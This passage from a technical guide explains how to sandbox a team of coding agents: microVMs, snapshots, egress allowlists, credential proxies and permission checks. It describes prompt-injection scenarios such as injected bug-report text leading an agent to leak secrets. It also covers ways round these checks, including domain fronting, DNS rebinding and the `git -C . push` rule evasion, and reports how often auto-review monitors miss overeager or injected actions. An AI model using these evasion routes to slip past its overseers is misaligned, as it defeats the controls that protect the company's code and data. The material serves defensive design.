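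Memory is a bigger concern. Anthropic puts Firecracker's overhead at less than 5 MiB per microVM, but the guest also needs memory for its kernel and for the files that kernel caches. Huang and colleagues report that one DeepSeek machine can host up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Dividing the memory of an average machine in the cluster by those numbers gives roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. Isolation accounts for only part of the fourfold gap, because DeepSeek also uses microVMs for heavier work, such as agents that operate a desktop.

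Small machines run out of memory sooner. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes tests with Firecracker on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory. A baseline that didn't ration memory ran out and completed 20% to 70% of its attempts. The *TenonAgent* system avoids this by reclaiming memory from microVMs whose agents are waiting for a model to answer.

Storage depends mainly on how many different images (saved file systems from which containers start) the agents need. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate that thousands of software tasks need up to 6 TB if each has its own image. Their agents instead share one general image of about 1.1 GB and install anything else they need during the task, which saves disk space but makes each run longer. Their containers used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, but the tasks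 were mostly scientific questions and documents, which need less memory than a web service.

### Fitting more sandboxes on a machine

These costs hardly matter for four agents, but they add up for a company that runs thousands. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured the share of an agent's total running cost that went on processors and memory for its sandbox. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, it was 16% with GPT-6 Sol and 74% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, so sandboxes account for a larger share of the total as models get cheaper.

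*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter sandbox to save resources during reinforcement learning, in which a coding agent attempts huge numbers of tasks and a training program rewards its successes. Each task gets a private directory. A mount namespace gives the task its own arrangement of directories, and the Linux command `chroot` makes the private directory look like the root of the file system. Instead of a container image, the system stores a compressed Python environment of about 100 MB and unpacks it when the task starts. It limits how many environments it unpacks at once so that the disk doesn't become the bottleneck.

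For the 50,000 tasks of a training set called SWE-smith, this cut storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, storage fell from 605 GB to 89 GB, a smaller saving in proportion. Agents trained in the two kinds of sandbox reached similar scores. The saving in preparation time depended on the load:

| Environments at once | Machines | Average preparation, containers | Average preparation, SWE-MiniSandbox |
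|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s |
| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s |

With 256 environments on one machine, almost all of the advantage disappeared, and complete runs took 551 seconds, compared with 431 seconds with containers. Spreading the same load over two machines restored the advantage.

The main drawback of SWE-MiniSandbox is weaker security. It doesn't use the cgroups that cap each container's resources, and its tasks share the host's kernel and Python installations. Yuan and colleagues say it is less suitable for untrusted or possibly malicious code. It is also slightly less accurate. When they scored the same repairs in both systems, 11 repairs by their larger model passed only in SWE-MiniSandbox, and none passed only in containers. They attribute the difference to tasks whose environment they couldn't fully reproduce, where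 they had removed failing tests or counted the task as passed. This has little effect on a training average, but a tester agent in such an environment could approve a broken parser.

The other way to save is to keep the containers and put more of them on each machine. An agent's sandbox is mostly idle while the model is generating its response, so many platforms overcommit, which means they accept more sandboxes than the machine could serve if all used their full allowance at once. When several agents start heavy commands at the same moment, every command slows down. The slowdown is harmless for an agent editing text, but it gives misleading results to an agent measuring how fast a program runs.

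TideSand overcommits too, but it controls when each command starts. The agent's requests to its model pass through a proxy, and if a response contains a shell command, the proxy holds it back until the machine has room. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. TideSand predicts how much processor capacity the command will need from the highest use among that sandbox's last three heavy commands. If the prediction is at least half of the sandbox's limit, it reserves the whole limit. It releases the response when

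$$U + P + r \le 0.7\,C$$

where $C$ is the number of processor cores, $U$ is the number in use, $P$ is the capacity reserved for recently released commands that haven't shown up in the measurements yet, and $r$ is the reservation for the new command. A similar rule covers traffic between the processor and memory.

When memory runs low, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and reads it back just before their next command. It also saves the full state of a few sandboxes before heavy commands. If the machine becomes overloaded anyway, it stops some of those commands, restores the saved state and runs them again later. It did this for fewer than 0.5% of commands.

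Li and colleagues recorded Claude Code working on three benchmarks with two models, then replayed the recordings on a server with 64 cores and 128 GB of memory. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as strict reservation, which starts a sandbox only when its full allowance is free. On one benchmark, strict reservation left the processors 77% idle for six hours.

Li and colleagues compared the policies using AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make algorithms faster. They took the same finished programs and scored them again under each policy. Compared with strict reservation, ordinary overcommitting changed the scores by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. TideSand changed them by −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. A repeat under strict reservation changed them by +1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. Li and colleagues call TideSand's error almost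 indistinguishable from that of the repeat, but this understates the difference, since TideSand's standard deviation is nearly three times as large.

TideSand runs on ordinary containers, so it adds no protection beyond theirs. Li and colleagues say that microVMs could replace the containers, but they didn't test this. They also found no ready method for keeping one sandbox's memory traffic from slowing another, so TideSand's timings aren't perfect. Rerunning a stopped command also carries a risk, because restoring the sandbox undoes changes to files and processes inside it but can't remove a branch that the command had already pushed.

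The date-fix team could tolerate ordinary overcommitting because its tests check dates, not speed. But if a test had a time limit, a busy machine could make a correct parser fail.

### One sandbox for the team or one for each agent

The four agents could share a sandbox, as they would in a single session of Claude Managed Agents. The tester would see the implementer's edits immediately, nobody would have to merge anything, and the team would install the project's packages only once. But the tester would also see half-finished edits. If it runs the test suite while the implementer is between two changes to the parser, the suite may fail because of a problem that the second change fixes. And when two agents edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's edit without warning.

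Separate sandboxes, like worktrees inside a shared sandbox, turn such lost edits into merge conflicts. However, git reports a conflict only when two changes touch the same or neighbouring lines. If the implementer renames the parsing function and the tester's new test calls it by the old name, git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict, and the suite then fails. The tester therefore has to run the full suite on the merged code, even if all the tests passed in the separate sandboxes.

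The case for separate sandboxes is stronger when injected text has misled one of the agents. In a shared sandbox, the tester's commands can change the implementer's files and read anything stored there. Sharing also makes the reviewer's limits hard to enforce, because a reviewer without the file-editing tool can still write to files if it can run commands for tests. If the reviewer has its own sandbox, the platform can mount the code as read-only, which blocks changes to it whichever command the model chooses. Tests often need to write temporary files, which Anthropic suggests handling with an overlay, a layer that stores changes without altering the files underneath. Anthropic also warns that a read-only copy of a project can still expose passwords kept in its files, so the platform should leave those files out.

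A shared package cache saves each sandbox from downloading the same libraries, but if the agents can write to it, a misled agent could alter a library that the other agents then run. The agents should have read-only access, and a job outside the team should fill the cache.

A team this small needs little extra memory. By Cheng and colleagues' figures, four containers would need about 200 MB when idle and 800 MB at peak, plus whatever the booking service uses.

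Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, give each agent in a team of three its own gVisor sandbox and its own set of capabilities. The agents communicate through a chat server that also runs under gVisor. The paper demonstrates that separation is practical but doesn't compare it with a shared sandbox, so the argument for separating the date-fix agents rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

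If memory is short, the company could run the whole team in one microVM, with each agent in its own container. This would protect the company's other machines and data about as well as four microVMs would, but it would protect the agents less well from one another because they would share a guest kernel.

### Snapshots and disposal

Starting a sandbox from a snapshot saves the minutes that cloning and installing would take. Cloudflare's snapshots copy a directory, Vercel's copy the sandbox's entire disk, and TideSand's also include running processes. If the tester's sandbox fails halfway through the test suite, the tester can continue the same run from a snapshot that includes processes, but has to start the suite again if the snapshot has only files.

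Restoring a large snapshot can be slow. Vercel runs each sandbox as a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and at first a quarter of its restores took more than 40 seconds. The company says that doing more of the work in parallel and keeping copies nearby brought three quarters of restores below one second.

Default settings are worth checking before a team relies on them. Cloudflare's snapshots expire after three days by default, so a team whose pull request waits a week for review could no longer count on restoring its snapshot. The snapshots also include files that git ignores. These usually include installed packages, which are useful to keep, but also local password files that developers keep out of the repository on purpose.

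A snapshot also preserves any damage. If a misled tester alters an installed library, every sandbox started from a later snapshot contains the altered library. The date-fix team should therefore take its snapshot after installing the packages but before any agent reads the public bug report.

When a job ends, the platform deletes the sandbox instead of cleaning it for the next job, which removes even damage that nobody noticed. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own microVM. DeepSeek's service for very short tasks instead runs them in reusable containers and cleans up after each as best it can. That saves start-up time, but leftovers from one task can reach the next. Deleting everything is safe only if the useful results are stored elsewhere. The date-fix team's branches are in the repository, and its session log has its own store.

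Because the agents read text from strangers and then run code, the team gets the stronger kind of sandbox. Each agent's container goes inside its own microVM, as at Vercel:

```yaml
execution_environment:
  # agent_loop, code, session_log and file_recovery stay as before
  sandbox_kind:  a separate microVM around each container
  workspace:     own copy of the repository; read-only for the reviewer, with an overlay for test output
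  package_cache: shared, read-only for all agents
  snapshot:      after installing packages, before any agent reads the bug report
  disposal:      delete all sandboxes once the pull request is open
  network:       # empty
```

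## How are network access and credentials kept narrow?

The date-fix team's file still has an empty `network` entry. The microVMs don't limit what an agent's code sends over a connection the platform allows, so if the tester's sandbox can reach the whole internet, one ordinary web request can carry the booking service's source code to a stranger.

Coding agents need some network connections. They install packages, which means running code that strangers published. They fetch repositories and bug reports, which can contain injected text. They push branches and call services such as issue trackers, and any of those calls can send data out. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide for users of Managed Agents, adds that even a request to fetch a page can change data on some sites, and that an agent may try another way after a site blocks it. Anthropic therefore tells developers not to treat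 the model's behaviour as a security control.

### Four ways to limit egress

The strictest way to control egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, is to block all of it. The cloud version of Codex comes close. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it installs dependencies with network access during a setup phase, and the agent then works offline unless the developer changes the setting. Codex also removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows how to do something similar by changing the network rules in a running sandbox. The platform allows access to GitHub and npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, until it has cloned the repository and installed the packages, and then blocks all web requests.

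Without outbound network access, there is no traffic to check, but the implementer can't download another library if it discovers midway that its fix needs one. An access level called "None" can also still allow some connections. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, it allows GitHub operations and the connection to Anthropic's own servers, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

An allowlist names the hosts that the sandbox may contact, and a proxy or firewall blocks the rest. The check often covers only the host's name. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Anthropic notes that the proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox reads the requested name without decrypting the traffic. It therefore can't distinguish a download from an upload, or the company's repository on github.com from an attacker's. Injected text could supply a token for the attacker's repository. Anthropic warns that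 allowing broad domains like github.com may let data out. It also warns of domain fronting, in which a program in the sandbox sends the proxy an allowed name but puts a different one inside the encrypted request. This can work when the same content delivery network serves both sites.

Ready-made allowlists are broader than they sound. In Managed Agents, turning on access to package managers also allows access to GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where anyone with an Amazon account can rent storage. The same entry can also mean different things on different platforms. In Managed Agents, `example.com` matches only that exact host, but in GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent, it also matches every subdomain.

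An allowlist also limits only the traffic that passes through it. GitHub's firewall covers commands that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or setup steps. Pluto Security tested Managed Agents from the outside and found that the network controls worked, but that the sandbox could also reach Anthropic infrastructure that wasn't on the configured list. An allowed domain can also lead to the wrong machine. In DNS rebinding, the domain's owner changes its address record to point into the company's internal network. Codex looks up the address before connecting and blocks private ones, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

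An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it, so the proxy can stand in for the destination, read the request and pass it on. The proxy can check the request's path, headers, content and method, such as GET, which fetches a page. In Cloudflare's example, a few lines of code allow only GET requests and log and refuse all others. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar setting in Codex's cloud version.

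A GET-only rule stops ordinary uploads, but a request can still carry data in its URL, such as a password used as a page name. The rule also breaks cloning over HTTPS, because git uses POST requests even to fetch. Useful rules therefore have to fit the particular service. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the default policy allows reading from GitHub but not writing, so the proxy blocks an agent's push even after the user has supplied a token. Inspection can't establish the purpose of a permitted request, since a commit that appears to contain test dates may contain disguised customer data.

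An internal package mirror is a server that holds the company's own copies of packages. The sandboxes download from the mirror, so the company can take the public registries off the allowlist. A mirror can check a package's name, version and checksum (a fingerprint of its contents). It can also hold back versions younger than, say, a week, which gives other people time to discover malicious code. It can't establish that an approved version is safe. The company also has to maintain the mirror, and a missing package can delay a job. If the mirror fetches any package on request from a public registry, the sandbox stays offline but can still receive new code from strangers.

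A package mirror works well with narrow network rules. GitHub's firewall, for example, can allow access to one project's folder on an internal package server instead of the whole server.

### Shared services connect separate sandboxes

If the mirror also accepts uploads, it carries the same risk as a writable package cache, because the implementer could publish a package that the tester then runs. Any service that several agents can write to, such as a test database or the comments on a bug report, is shared state, however well the platform separates their sandboxes. Agents can also use such a service to pass messages that the platform neither carries nor records. A package service also played a part in OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026.

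An allowlist doesn't reveal the problem, because the agents legitimately need the host. The platform has to decide separately who may read from a service and who may write to it. In Cloudflare's example for file storage, the proxy puts the sandbox's identifier in front of every path, so two sandboxes that request the same file name get different files.

The repository can't be split up like this, since the agents are supposed to share it. But the platform can limit each agent's write access to its own branch, and an agent that fetches another agent's branch should run the code only inside its own sandbox, as it would with any untrusted code.

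### Four ways to authorise one push

The implementer has committed its change and runs `git push` in its sandbox. Git connects to GitHub, which accepts the commits only with a credential that permits writing to the booking-service repository. How that credential reaches GitHub determines who else can use it.

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program. Git can use a token stored there, but every other program the agent starts can read it too, including the test suite and any library it loads. The original version of Managed Agents exposed its tokens in much the same way, and Cloudflare calls this method the least secure.

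A GitHub token often grants more access than an agent needs. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists `repo` as the scope needed to clone a private repository or open a pull request, and on GitHub that scope covers every repository the account can access. Anyone who uses a Claude Code cloud environment can read its variables, so Anthropic advises against storing credentials in them.

A short-lived token limited to one repository reduces the damage from theft, because a thief could use it only on the booking service's repository and only until it expires. GitHub's fine-grained tokens also let a team grant permissions separately. A guide by ESIIL, an environmental data science lab at the University of Colorado, recommends write access to a repository's contents for pushing branches and a separate permission for opening pull requests.

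To avoid issuing such tokens by hand, a platform can give the sandbox an identity token that proves which job it is running. The sandbox then exchanges this for a very short-lived access token. Cloudflare notes that many services don't support the exchange, so the platform may have to build it. The sandbox still holds a working token, which can be copied in seconds.

Managed Agents has used a third route for git. Anthropic says that when the service sets up a sandbox, it clones the repository with the access token and configures the local git remote (the stored address git pushes to) to use that token. The implementer can then push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is stored, which matters to anyone copying the idea because git saves a token placed in a remote's address as plain text in the repository's configuration file, where any command can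 read it. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic says GitHub tokens are stored in a vault outside the sandbox.

A vault is a separate store for secrets, and a credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds those secrets to approved requests. Managed Agents uses both for tools that agents reach through MCP. The agent's call goes to the proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential.

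Claude Code's cloud sessions apply the idea to git. The git program in the sandbox presents a limited credential made for the proxy. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy verifies that credential and checks the contents of the push, including whether it goes to the configured branch. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub. An attacker who copies the limited credential from the sandbox still doesn't have the GitHub token.

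Cloudflare adds credentials at the network layer, so it doesn't need a special git service. Its proxy intercepts every request to a chosen host and adds a secret to the headers, and it can look up a different secret for each sandbox. The program that sends the request doesn't need the secret or any information about the proxy.

But some programs won't run without a token, so a platform can put a placeholder in the sandbox. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this for agents on Google's Gemini API. The agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy" so that GitHub's command-line program will run, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer placeholders.

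Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes two limits of placeholders. A program has to send the placeholder unchanged so that the real secret can replace it. If the program uses the placeholder to compute a signature, as it would for a request to Amazon's cloud, the signature is wrong. The replacement also works only on outgoing traffic, so if a service answers a login with a new token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

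Developers can limit the hosts for which the proxy inserts the secret. Without that limit, the proxy could replace a placeholder with the real secret in a request to an attacker's server. By default, the proxy inserts the secret into both the headers and the body of a request. Anthropic considers it safer to insert it only into the headers, because agents often build the body from the content they are working with.

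### What narrow tokens and proxies leave open

Anthropic argues against leaving a token exposed to an agent just because its permissions are limited, since this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Whoever sets the permissions can rule out only the harmful uses they think of, and a more capable model, or an attacker steering one, may find others.

Permission to push a branch may give an agent access to passwords that its sandbox lacks, even if a person reviews every change before the merge. At many companies, a push starts an automatic build, which runs the branch's own test script and may have access to those passwords. Kilo, which makes a coding agent, writes that a GitHub token meant for reading one repository and opening a pull request can often do a lot more.

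This is a good argument against relying on narrow tokens alone, but a proxy relies on a similar assumption. The implementer can start that build without holding the token, as long as the proxy permits the push. Text injected into the bug report might also lead the implementer to commit a configuration file full of passwords to its own branch. The host is on the allowlist and the branch is the right one, so the proxy would add a valid credential to the push that leaks the file.

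The proxy prevents an attacker from stealing the token and using it later from another machine, outside the proxy's checks and log. That is a large gain, but the proxy doesn't prevent misuse of permitted actions, so the permissions behind it should be narrow too.

Limits enforced by the services an agent connects to help because they apply whatever happens in the sandbox. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* notes that the company's coding agent can't bypass a repository's branch protections or required reviews. The company that runs the booking service could also withhold secrets from builds of the agents' branches. The platform can ask for approval each time an agent attempts an action that is too risky to permit in general.

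### Why each agent needs its own identity

If all four agents push with the same credential, GitHub attributes every push to the same account. The author name in a commit doesn't reliably identify the agent, since any process can set it to any text. Commits from Claude Code's cloud sessions include a link to the session by default, which helps a reviewer find the right run. But the link is also text in the commit message, and a misled agent could write a different one.

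A proxy's log is better evidence, because the proxy can identify the sandbox behind each request and the agents can't edit the log. Chalk's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a gateway whose logs tie each call to the workload that made it. With such a log, four agents could share one GitHub account, although people who see only GitHub's history couldn't tell them apart.

Agents in a single session of Managed Agents share its credentials, which is another reason to run the date-fix team as four sessions. In a single session, GitHub would receive the same credential from every agent, and developers could tell which agent had issued a command only from the session log. Developers can restrict an agent by declaring only the MCP servers it needs, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't work for agents that the lead defines during the run, because they get the lead's servers.

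With four sessions, each agent can have its own vault, and the company can stop one agent without stopping the rest. If it deletes the tester's credential, Managed Agents applies the change to the running session without a restart.

### The team's hosts and tokens

The date-fix team gets an inspecting proxy, an internal mirror and a separate token for each role. Every token is short-lived, covers only the booking-service repository and stays in the vault.

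| Role | Hosts | What the proxy permits | Token permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | GitHub's API | Read the bug report and the branches, open a pull request | Read issues and contents, write pull requests |
| Implementer | GitHub for git only, package mirror | Fetch, push to its own branch, download packages | Write contents |
| Tester | GitHub for git only, package mirror | Fetch, push to its own branch, download packages | Write contents |
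| Reviewer | GitHub for git only | Fetch | Read contents |

The reviewer sends its comments through the team's messages, so it doesn't need to write anything on GitHub. The implementer merges the tester's new test into its branch, and the lead opens the pull request from that branch, so the lead doesn't need permission to push. GitHub's permission to write contents isn't limited to one branch, so the proxy has to check the branch and the repository has to protect its main branch.

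The lead agent is the hardest to secure because it reads the public bug report and publishes text in a pull request. If the repository is public, the lead can leak private material by quoting it in that text, and neither the allowlist nor the token prevents this. The lead's context should therefore contain as little private material as possible.

```yaml
execution_environment:
  # the other entries stay as before
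  network:
    default:     blocked
    route:       inspecting proxy outside the sandboxes
    hosts:       by role, as in the table
    packages:    internal mirror; agents can download but not publish
    credentials: short-lived tokens in a vault, one per agent; the proxy adds them
    identity:    one per agent, logged with every request
```

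## Who decides whether a tool call may run?

The date-fix team's file now limits what a running command can reach, but its `tool_permissions` entry is still empty. The sandbox can't replace that entry because it doesn't protect the work in an agent's own workspace.

Suppose the implementer has written a new file, `regions.py`, which gives the date order for each customer's region, and hasn't committed it yet. The tests fail in a way that makes no sense to the model. It suspects stray files from an earlier attempt and requests this command:

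```bash
git clean -fd && make test
```

The second half runs the tests. The first half deletes files that git doesn't track yet, and `regions.py` is one of them.

### One call, check by check

Claude Code's documentation describes each check that a tool call passes through. The first is the list of tools that the harness describes to the model, since only those can run. If a rule denies a whole tool, such as `Bash` (the shell tool), Claude Code removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls.

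Hooks come next. A hook is a company's own program, which it can register to inspect a call before it runs and which can refuse the call. In general, a hook's approval doesn't override a permission rule that refuses the call or sends it to a person.

Claude Code then checks the refuse rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, regardless of how specific the others are. A rule that refuses `aws *` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows that exact command. Claude Code splits the implementer's request at the `&&` and checks each half. Both halves need permission, and if either is refused, the whole command is blocked. If the developer has allowed `make test` but written no rule about `git clean`, the rules leave the request undecided.

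The permission mode determines what happens to undecided requests. According to Anthropic, Manual mode sends the request to a person to decide, `dontAsk` mode refuses it, and `bypassPermissions` mode runs it. Auto mode sends it to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default.

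Before the classifier reviews a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and adds the result to the classifier's input. By default the classifier blocks `git clean -fd`. The implementer's model gets the reason for the block as the result of its tool call and can then look for a safer step, such as listing the untracked files first.

If a person or the classifier had approved the command, it would have run in the sandbox, which would have protected everything except `regions.py`.

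| Check | What it examines | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the model may request | Fixed code |
| Hook | The whole call | A program that the company supplies |
| Permission rules | The tool's name and the text of its arguments | Fixed code |
| Permission mode | Whether anything has decided the call yet | Fixed code |
| Review | The call and some of its context | A person's or a model's judgement |
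| Sandbox | What the running process tries to do | Fixed code in the operating system or virtual machine |

The table leaves out instructions to the agent because they affect what the model attempts, not what the harness permits. Auto mode is a partial exception, because its classifier treats a user's message such as "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But the classifier reads that instruction from the transcript each time, so it can be lost when the harness summarises old messages. Anthropic recommends a refuse rule for any restriction that must always apply.

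Fixed code is predictable but can still be wrong. A rule that refuses `git push *` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. The rule that allows `make test` doesn't control what the command runs, because that is defined in the repository's makefile, which the implementer can edit.

Codex's agent works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval only when it needs to cross the boundary, for example to use the network. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user and gives a reason, but the sandbox doesn't get any larger. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

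The main limit of this design, listed in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, is that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Deleting `regions.py` doesn't cross one, so no one would review it. The date-fix team therefore also needs a check on destructive commands inside the workspace, or at least frequent commits.

### Approval fatigue

People approve almost every undecided call they review, so human review may be less safe than it seems. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

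Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had them do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through.

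The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These limitations don't explain as easily why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic classifies 5% as allowing any shell command and another 43% as allowing an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can start any other program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in `bypassPermissions` mode. So when prompts appear too often, users eventually suppress them and lose the protection.

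A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut them by 84% in its internal use. Cursor, the maker of a code editor with built-in agents, reported in 2026 that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things in different products, so the difference between their figures is weak evidence of whose sandbox is better.

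When Claude Code's command sandbox is on, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt by default, even if a rule requires a prompt for all shell commands. Narrower rules, such as one that requires a prompt for `git push *`, still apply. The sandbox removes prompts for actions whose damage stays inside it, so in Manual mode `git clean -fd` could run without anyone seeing it.

Auto mode reduces interruptions further. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports nine times as much work between interruptions as under the previous default.

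People may also give better answers when they see fewer prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of ordinary permission requests. Fatigue from frequent prompts doesn't explain the whole difference, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Still, it makes sense to save a person's attention for a few decisions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a pull request.

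### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can let a dangerous action through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Making the reviewer more cautious usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Auto mode's classifier, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, handles this trade-off in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about it in a second stage before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

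The second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the share that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier to approve a call, and the tool output because injected instructions usually arrive there. Without the output, though, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

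In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it detected that the agent was about to overwrite a branch's history, but took "clean up the PR" as permission to do so. People make this mistake too, and a longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't correct it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had held back.

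*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation from 2026, reported a much worse figure. It used tasks where the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope isn't, such as a request to clean up branches that doesn't name them. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code produced 253 actions across 128 scenarios, and another Claude model, supplemented by human checks, judged which ones went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that did (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (19.8%).

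Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and reverse them through version control, but an agent in the benchmark could cause some of the harm by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it reviewed.

The benchmark consists entirely of unclear cases, its results depend on which actions the judges counted as dangerous, and it tested an early version of auto mode. It therefore doesn't show that auto mode misses four dangerous actions in five in ordinary use. But it shows that a reviewer with a 0.4% false-positive rate on routine work can be unreliable when the instructions are vague, so the lead's assignments should name exact branches and files.

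OpenAI published its results for Auto-review in April 2026 in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). According to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026), the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, 99.3% of prompt injections and 96.1% of the dangerous actions in a test set called MonitoringBench. It approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, so it wrongly refused at most 0.9% of them. Codex interrupted users roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

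| Reviewer | Test set | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls | Not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured | Anthropic, March 2026 |
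| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Not reported | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 253 actions under vague instructions | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub, 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Overeager actions | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of real requests | Vaughan, August 2026 |
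| Codex Auto-review | Prompt injections | 0.7% | As above | Vaughan, August 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | MonitoringBench | 3.9% | As above | Vaughan, August 2026 |

The rows come from different test sets, so readers can't use them to rank the two products. The Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, ran the same attacks against both. None succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

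That comparison is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Codex's sandbox and reviewer together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test used a specially built browser connection, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

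### How permissions pass through a team

A permission rule for one agent may not apply to the agents it starts. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, as Anthropic documented them in October 2026, teammates start in the lead's permission mode, so if the lead skips all permission prompts, every teammate does too. The exception is `dontAsk`, the mode that refuses everything a developer hasn't approved in advance, which teammates don't inherit.

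Each teammate starts in the lead's mode, and a user can change an individual teammate's mode only after it has started. This makes the mode a poor way to enforce "edit nothing" for the date-fix team's reviewer. If the lead's mode accepts file edits, the reviewer can edit files too until someone changes its mode.

Role definitions do better. A developer can describe a reviewer once in a file and list the tools it may use:

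```yaml
name: reviewer
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
```

Claude Code then limits the reviewing teammate to reading and searching files, plus the messaging and task-list tools that the team needs. The reviewer can't edit anything through its own tools, whatever mode it inherits, but it also can't run the tests. Adding `Bash` would let it run them, but would also let it write files. The permission rules don't distinguish between the roles, because teammates load the same settings. A rule that lets the implementer push without asking also lets a reviewer with a shell push.

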